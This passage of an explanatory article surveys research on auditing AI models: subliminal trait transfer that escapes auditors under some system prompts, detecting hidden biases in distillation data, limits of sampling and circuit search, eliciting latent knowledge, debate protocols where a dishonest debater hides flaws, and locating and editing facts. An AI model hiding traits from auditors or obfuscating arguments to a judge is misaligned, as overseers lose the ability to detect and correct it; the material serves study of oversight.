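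The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction given to a model before the conversation starts. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using one of three system prompts: the default prompt of the open model Qwen, a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, or an empty prompt. They tested each student with all three. The table shows the share of replies at rank 8 that mentioned a wolf. Before training, the share was 8.9%.

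| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in nearly every reply under that prompt, but in fewer than one in a hundred under Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who tested it only with the Qwen prompt would have seen no sign of the preference.

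Someone with access to the weights could do better. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by applying the LoRA correction only where the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt. But they knew what to look for because they had created the preferences themselves.

They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of particular training settings. This is well supported for the open models they tested, but it may not hold for commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models by retraining them through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service adjusts the weights, so outside researchers can't check whether the same explanation applies.

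### What a reader of the data can find

A person who read all 10,000 lists would find only numbers and would not learn about the preference, which is what an auditor would want to know. Hinton's comparison uses bits to measure how much knowledge is passed on, but here the student and the human reader receive the same bits and only the student acquires the preference. It does so because it starts with nearly the same parameters as the teacher.

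Programs can find some traces of a teacher model's trait in its training data for a student. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers located the signal at tokens where the teacher's prediction differs from that of a model without the trait. When the researchers excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) tested a narrower version, excluding only the first such token in each example. Its measure of how strongly the student had taken on the teacher's trait still rose from 1.1 with 10,000 examples to 7.1 with 60,000, compared with a rise from 2.0 to 8.5 without the exclusion. Removing only the first such token left most of the signal, especially in the larger dataset. An auditor would also need to run both the teacher and a version of it without the trait to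 find every such token, and outsiders rarely have both.

Some hidden biases can also pass between models from different companies when the data is ordinary prose. Jürß and Liò looked for traces of these biases in prose datasets from which a filter had removed every open mention of the bias. The biases concerned subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and the United Kingdom. Jürß and Liò used a program to convert each answer in a dataset into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same question. They averaged the differences over the whole dataset and looked for the 20 terms closest to that average in a vocabulary of several hundred topics.

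When Jürß and Liò used an unbiased version of the same teacher for comparison, at least one of the 20 terms was related to the true bias for 97% of the datasets. The method wrongly pointed to any given other bias 7% of the time. The figures were 57% and 11% when they did not assume they knew the teacher and used other models for comparison. The terms tended to reveal the general area of the bias, such as religion, rather than its exact subject.

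The trace is in the dataset as a whole, not in single answers, so a person who approves examples one at a time will miss it. Jürß and Liò's task was easier than it would be in practice, because every answer came from a biased teacher and each dataset had only one bias. Their method also can't distinguish text that favours a subject from text that opposes it. Still, it did not need a list of suspected biases in advance, so it is useful for an audit with no particular target.

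### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

In these experiments a machine learned something that people could not see, but an audit has to pass knowledge from a machine to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) attempted this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many concepts human players use can be read from AlphaZero's activations, although the program trained without human games. Schut and colleagues searched instead for concepts that human players lack.

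The researchers defined a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that helps explain a plan. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many sequences of moves and selects the most promising one. The researchers compared the activations along the chosen sequence with those along weaker alternatives. They looked for a direction on which the chosen sequence scored higher at every step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. Many directions might meet this condition, so they preferred one that used few neurons. They focused on two late layers, where the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than those from grandmasters' games.

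This produced far more candidates than anyone could study, so the researchers applied two filters. The first was a form of distillation. They trained a student network that did not know a candidate concept to match AlphaZero's full move probabilities in positions that illustrated it, and dropped the candidate if the student did not get better at similar positions. This removed 97.6% of candidates. The second filter compared the remaining concepts with patterns in the activations from human games and removed 27.1% of them as not new. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

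For each surviving concept, the researchers collected positions where the best plan depended on it. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king, and most players would capture a piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

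Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the start, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

These gains rest on very few puzzles. If the puzzles were evenly divided, each stage had 12 to 16, so the smallest gain could be one extra puzzle out of 16 and the largest five out of 12. The study had no control group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the format. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is more cautious than the preprint and says the results "suggest" an improvement. The players' comments do support the idea that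 they understood the plans.

The study is encouraging for targeted audits because it found some concepts that people could apparently learn, even though the concepts were not known at the start. It is less encouraging for full coverage. Many of the rejected candidates were probably noise, but the filter for teachability would also have removed any real concept that was hard to teach, and an auditor might need to know about exactly those concepts.

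The method also relied on exceptionally skilled people and an unusually convenient subject. Chess has centuries of recorded human play for comparison, and AlphaZero's search readily generates better and worse plans. The grandmasters still learned from examples rather than definitions, because Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. An auditor who learned this way might recognise a pattern without being able to explain it in a report, so others would have to study the examples to understand it.

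### Checking what a machine reports

The grandmasters had good reason to trust AlphaZero's moves, because it plays better chess than any person. People have to check most machine-generated claims before believing them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by one of its models. If each one took an expert a week to check, one person would need about fourteen years to check them all, and few experts could judge more than a small part of the collection.

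OpenAI had already described the difficulty in February, when it released its model's attempts at ten research problems. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review". Producing a proof can be much cheaper than checking it. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten older problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The programmer Simon Willison, in *1st August 2026*, put the claimed cost at less than $2,000 per problem. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Without that number, readers who check the ten published proofs still can't tell how often the model fails.

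Machine-checked proofs remove part of the work of checking a result. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a proof in enough detail for a small program to verify every step, so a reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to go through the steps by hand. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a statement from OpenAI that people used the model to write up the August results and that the model then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the release included a 249-page manuscript and that none of the ten Lean proofs contained "sorry", the word an author puts in place of a missing step.

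People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one the author meant. If a slip turned a statement about even numbers into one about numbers that are both even and odd, Lean would accept a proof, because no such number exists and so there can be no counterexample. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* lists other questions that remain for experts, including whether a result is new and whether it matters. A verified proof can also leave people certain that a theorem is true without any idea why.

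An auditor who needs to know whether a model can produce a dangerous result may only need to confirm that the result is correct, even if they don't understand it. But Lean can check a claim only if someone can state it exactly, and auditors don't know how to do that for a claim such as "this model believes it is being tested".

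## What can be proved about inspecting a model

Nobody can read everything a model has learned, so auditors usually test a sample of its outputs and draw conclusions about the rest. Probability theory shows how much they can conclude from such a sample. Other proofs apply to auditors who search the network for the parts that produce a behaviour, or who have AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

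### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model responds badly to a fraction p of queries, and an auditor tests n queries drawn independently at random. Each test has a probability of 1 − p of finding nothing wrong, so the probability that all n find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can reject any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies:

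(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no instances of a behavior in n tests can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the rate of bad responses could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the product receives a billion queries a day, that allows up to 300,000 bad responses a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower that upper limit to one a day, the auditor would need three billion clean tests. Someone also has to judge each response. At a minute each, 10,000 responses would take one person about a month of work, and three billion would take 25,000 working years.

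The bound holds only for queries like the ones tested. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one real query in a million but in none of the auditor's sources. No number of tests drawn from those sources would lower the risk from that phrase. People who want to misuse a model search for its weak points, so their queries are very unlike a random sample. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 questions, they may reveal little more than 100 tests would, which would put the bound at 3%. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some hidden modifications to a model are undetectable by any efficient test.

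Even with a representative sample, the rule only limits how often a model shows something and can't establish whether the model has learned it. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a model failed in 1,000 attempts to give an answer that the probe ranked first. The rule shows that its chance of giving that answer is below 0.3%, but not that the chance is zero.

### Forecasting from near misses

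A pass-or-fail test that tries each query once will probably not distinguish a query that never produces weapon instructions from one that produces them once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's chance of producing such output, which they called its elicitation probability. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

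The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Under this assumption, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries had a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 had 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

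To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, and a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was too low more than twice as often.

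Small probabilities also add up. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad response is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With a billion queries that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, the result is 63%. No single query in that deployment would look dangerous.

Jones and colleagues therefore give auditors a way to anticipate failures that have not yet occurred, which the rule of three can't do, but the auditor must assume that the straight line continues. The experiments extended it by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would extend it by a factor of a million. The researchers did not study differences between test queries and real ones, so the method doesn't help with the secret phrase or the determined attacker.

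### Searching for the circuit behind a behaviour

An auditor with access to the weights can search for the circuit, the part of the network that produces a behaviour, instead of sampling the behaviour itself. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how the computation needed for such searches grows with network size. The analysis covers multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of the layers in language models.

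One problem in inspecting a model is finding a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are switched off. The whole network always qualifies, so the auditor wants a small set. A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit that matches a network's behavior is NP-hard, even when the circuit has to match the network on only one input. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Matching the network on every possible input is harder still, unless two levels of difficulty that theorists believe to be distinct are the same. The problem remains hard for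 shallow networks. Accepting a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty either, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

A circuit that matches the model on an auditor's entire test set can still diverge from it on other text. Researchers have observed such failures, which they call interpretability illusions. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their own results partly explain these failures.

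Some weaker questions can be answered efficiently. An auditor can quickly find the neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. An auditor can also find a sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be essential, for example by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change still produces the original output, and the neuron whose removal changed the output is essential to it. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 removals. However, the circuit may contain many other neurons that contribute nothing, so it may not explain much.

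Checking for backup components is also feasible if the auditor suspects only a few neurons. A group of 20 has about a million subsets, and a computer can switch off each subset in turn to see whether the behaviour persists. The problem becomes intractable again for large groups, which matters to auditors because language models often have backup components.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the networks that training produces may be far more orderly. Programs already solve many practical instances of satisfiability, an NP-hard problem about logical formulas. Adolfi and colleagues show that auditors could translate the single-input circuit problem into that form and use the same programs. They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing search methods often give conflicting results or return circuits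 that don't reproduce the behaviour. That evidence concerns today's methods and doesn't show that better ones are impossible. The proofs give auditors a reason to ask what any fast method has given up: the smallest circuit, agreement on all inputs, or a guarantee of success.

### How understanding shortens a proof

If researchers understand a network, they can use that understanding to prove things about its behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much computation this saves. They trained 151 very small models to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer could prove each model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. The average accuracy across the models was 99.92%.

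The researchers then found that the models do this using attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each token. When a number increases by 1, its weight is multiplied by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 480 times as much weight as 45. The model then copies the token with the most weight.

They wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. In the table, an unexplained dimension is a quantity that the explanation doesn't supply, so the proof must take it from the weights.

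| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder handling of leftovers | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. The researchers used the way these models combine their parts to show that a model that is right on the relevant simple inputs must also be right on the mixed ones. This reduced the computation by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof reduced the computation by another factor of 16, but its guarantee fell by 25 points.

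The models are the same in every row, so only the guarantee gets weaker. A short proof replaces parts of the network with a simplified description, and its guarantee must cover the worst possible effect of whatever the description leaves out. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +1 or −1. If they are random, their total is typically around 10 in size, but a proof that doesn't show that they cancel must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several tables of weights separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a neural network.

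This is good evidence that understanding a model has measurable value, since an explanation that omits something important produces a weaker guarantee. But these models had one layer and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so any proof about all of them would require far better explanations than researchers now have. Gross and colleagues suggest aiming for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which would make proofs easier but less certain.

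### When nobody has the right answers

The small models' task was to find the largest of four numbers, so the proofs had an exact standard for a correct answer. There is no such standard for what a model believes. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the task of getting a model to report what it knows, and explained why ordinary training may not achieve it.

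"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might have information that reveals the theft, while a person looking at the screen would see nothing wrong. Developers could train the system to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where people know the truth. In all those cases, "say what is true" and "say what a person watching the screen would believe" lead to the same answers, so the developers wouldn't know which rule the system had learned. The rules give different answers only when people are fooled, and those are the cases where a correct answer matters most.

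Probes trained on labelled facts face the same difficulty when no person can supply the labels. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way around it in 2023 with contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without any labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe how it works. The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and give the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe reads the activations for each version and outputs a probability that it is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise:

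loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities that don't clearly favour one option over the other. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. One that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45. The idea was that a model's knowledge should satisfy these conditions and little else in its activations would.

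Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies these conditions equally well. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both parts of the loss would then be zero for every question, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. The theorem shows that such a probe can exist, but not that training will find it or that a simple probe can express the property.

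The researchers tested this in practice on positive and negative movie reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Without these words, probes trained on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. The activations still contained information about the reviews, but the method picked out a more prominent feature instead.

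In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of whether each review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half the probes trained with contrast-consistent search gave her wrong answers on company texts and right answers on other texts. These probes differed only in their random starting values, so an auditor who trained just one could easily have missed the problem.

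The experiments don't prove that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the movie reviews, a probe might only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Either way, the probe wasn't detecting the model's knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later tried to fix this by grouping similar activations and removing the differences between groups before training the probe. This can remove a distraction such as "Banana", but an auditor still can't confirm that what remains is the model's knowledge.

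Burns had suggested that a model may contain only a few truth-like properties, in which case researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what many different groups believe. A model that writes convincingly as an astrologer probably represents what astrologers think is true, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. They disagree about how many such properties real models have, and the theorem doesn't settle this.

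### Letting two models argue

A person who can't check a large claim may still be able to judge a dispute about it. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a human picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They narrow the disagreement until the only question left is which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

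Narrowing works quickly because each round can halve the material in dispute. An argument of a trillion steps can shrink to a single step in about 40 rounds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the original theoretical result that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs at most log₂ m + 3 queries if a circuit of m logic gates could check the whole debate. For an input of a million bits, that is around 20 queries.

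These results depend on strong assumptions. The judge must answer the final small question correctly, the debaters must really compete, and training must bring them close to their best play. The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw in a false argument, which it sometimes can't do.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show both debaters that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater can find out which without factorising the number, and that would take too long. The honest debater picks an interval to challenge, probably picks the wrong one, and loses. This is an obfuscated argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues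 report that people produced such arguments in earlier debate experiments without being told to.

In their solution, one model, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, or by about one point if the flaw is hidden the same way in another round. Because the reward depends on the size of the error, the prover earns little by hiding the flaw.

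The protocol guarantees that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can on average defeat a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. An argument is suitable if it doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so if each has probability ε of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability at most 4ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the 4 here the stability parameter, ρ. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10.

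The protocol rejects an argument that is too delicate, even if it is true. That is the safer error for an auditor worried about false assurances, but some correct findings would never get through. The guarantees also require a lot of computation. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with d levels, which is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that for the reward to show who was right. In the proof, the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, and also with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims at each level. For ten claims, 2³ᑫ is about a billion. A trained model might do better than the procedure in the proof, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

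Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose in the July 2026 version of their paper that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error.

Experiments give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges were more accurate when they heard two advocates argue than when they heard only one, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. When the single advocate was a person, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the advocate obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had reason to point out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that debate improves human judgments but has mixed effects on weaker AI judges, sometimes making them less accurate. This matters because a sizeable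 audit would probably need AI judges for most of its debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system. All four succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger.

Debate can help an auditor answer questions that come down to something a person can check, such as whether a program contains a back door. It is less useful for deciding whether a model believes it is being tested. The debaters could narrow that dispute to a single activation, but the judge would still need to know what the activation means.

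## Studies of single facts inside a model

An auditor who can't tell what an activation means might start with a fact that everyone already knows. If researchers could locate such a fact inside a model and confirm when it was present and when it was gone, auditors would have a method to extend to less familiar material. Researchers have tried this on simple facts, such as the location of a landmark, but their early answers have not held up well.

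### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a way to find the activations that a model relies on when it recalls a fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they record every activation while the model processes the prompt.
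2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activation at one token and one layer, then let the model continue.

If the right answer returns, the restored activation must carry information that the model needs. The measure is called the indirect effect:

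indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Suppose the model gives Seattle a probability of 92% in the clean run, almost 0% in the corrupted run and 50% in the restored run. The activation then has an indirect effect of about 50 percentage points, a little over half of the drop the noise caused.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. At that token, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. The researchers proposed that MLPs in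 the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of its name.

Causal tracing measures activations, so it is evidence about the knowledge a model is using. It takes a further inference to conclude that a fact is stored in the weights of the layers that tracing identifies.

### Editing the weights

To test that inference, Meng and colleagues changed the weights directly with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat one table of weights in an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first compute a key k\*, which is the average activation inside the MLP at the end of "Space Needle" across a set of short random openings. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" without changing much else about how it describes the Space Needle. Finally, they replace W with:

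Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the memory now returns Paris for the Space Needle. The table C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other facts. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after the edit, up from 22.2%.

The edit shows that these weights can control what the model states, but it could work by overriding a fact stored elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that this probably happens often in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, had learned. For some of these facts, causal tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model. If tracing shows where a fact is stored,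 an edit should work best in the layers it points to.

The tracing result barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. Edits in layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits in every other tested layer except the last achieved more than 96%. The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13 in layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

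Edits worked at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This is a problem for auditors, because if someone can overwrite a fact from nearly any layer, a successful edit is very weak evidence of where the fact was. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative in a task they had designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise, but the choice of layer still predicted the edit's success much better. Their result shows that tracing is a poor guide to which weights to change, but not that it misidentifies the activations in use.

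### Google DeepMind's attempt to explain the lookup

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how a model's weights look up a fact. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

The researchers worked out in outline how the model recalls an athlete's sport. The first two attention layers gather the parts of the athlete's name onto its last token. Five MLP layers then convert the combined name into activations from which a simple probe can read the sport, and attention in later layers carries the sport to the end of the prompt. With most of the rest of the model removed, those five layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

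The team could not explain what happens inside the five layers. One hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise a full name in a single step, but the neurons supplying the answer depended on earlier neurons that had already combined the names. Another was that the early layers scramble each name into a unique code, which the later layers look up. A probe should then find no trace of the sport in the early layers, but its accuracy improved steadily through them.

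After six or seven months of full-time work, the team largely gave up and recommended treating these layers as a black box. They suspected there may be little to understand. Knowing that Michael Jordan plays basketball does not help predict what George Brett plays, so a network has to memorise each case, and nothing forces it to do so in an orderly way. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The five layers had about 10,000 neurons each, so 1,500 facts were too few to determine how they work.

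The team could detect when the model was using a fact but failed to explain how it stored that fact. After the model read a basketball player's name, they could tell from the activations that it had retrieved the sport, but they had no way to list from the weights all the athletes it had learned about. They acknowledged that, without understanding the mechanism, it might be hard to verify that they had found every fact these layers supply.

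### Tests on newer models

These early studies used models that are small and old by current standards, and later work suggests that their findings about which layers matter for recalling facts do not hold for all models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs mattered most, as in the earlier studies. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, the early attention layers mattered more.

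Choe and colleagues tried to confirm this by holding those attention layers in their corrupted state, but the effect barely changed. Another method, which set each part's contribution to zero, again pointed to attention. Two reasonable methods for finding which parts a model uses had given conflicting results on the same models, and the researchers had to decide which to believe.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked how many layers must process a name before a model can recall a fact about it. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they chose some layers to process Merkel's name and filled the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not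 "English", it did not need the layers in between to process Merkel's name. They searched until they found a set from which no layer could be dropped.

Llama needed an average of 5.9 steps and Qwen 8.0, counting the initial representation of the name. A third of the sets in Llama and more than three-quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer. In about 80% of cases, the search also found an alternative set, usually longer and deeper in the network, that produced the same answer. Hochman and colleagues think this could explain the puzzle about editing. A name has to pass through several stages before the model can answer, and an edit at any necessary stage can change the result, wherever the knowledge is stored.

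The search did not cover every combination of layers, so there may be more backup routes. The researchers also do not know whether the models use these routes when nobody interferes with them. An auditor who disables one route and sees the answer disappear has learned that the model used that route, but the fact may still be stored and another route may still reach it.

Edits that work individually can also fail when many are made in sequence. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME and its successor MEMIT lost almost all their effect on two Llama models during long series of edits. The paper proposes a competing method, so independent confirmation would be useful.

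### Facts that a model stores but cannot state

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. This happened when Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one fixed biography per imaginary person. If a model does produce a fact when asked, an auditor may not need to know where the fact is stored.

The reason is that a model can learn to predict a fact from the whole passage before it without connecting that fact to the person's name. Suppose the only text about an invented person reads "Anna Reed was born on 2 October 1996. She spent her early years in Princeton." The model can learn to predict "Princeton" from the name and date together. The question "Where did Anna Reed grow up?" gives only the name, so the model may not be able to answer it. When the biographies varied in wording and order, the name was the only reliable clue, so the model had to use it.

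Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with probes. In models trained on varied biographies, a probe could recover a person's details from the activations at the name. In models trained on fixed biographies, it mostly could not, and the details became recoverable only as the model approached the relevant words in the original text. The model had stored the fact, but neither a direct question nor a probe at the name would have revealed it. Varied biographies of some people also made it easier to extract facts about others who had only one biography, which suggests that training can teach a model to store facts in general so that they can be recovered from the name.

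Whether a model can recall a fact can also depend on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the right name was no more likely than random words when a prompt gave the description and asked for the name. Training a model to predict the next word directly strengthens only the link from the name to the description.

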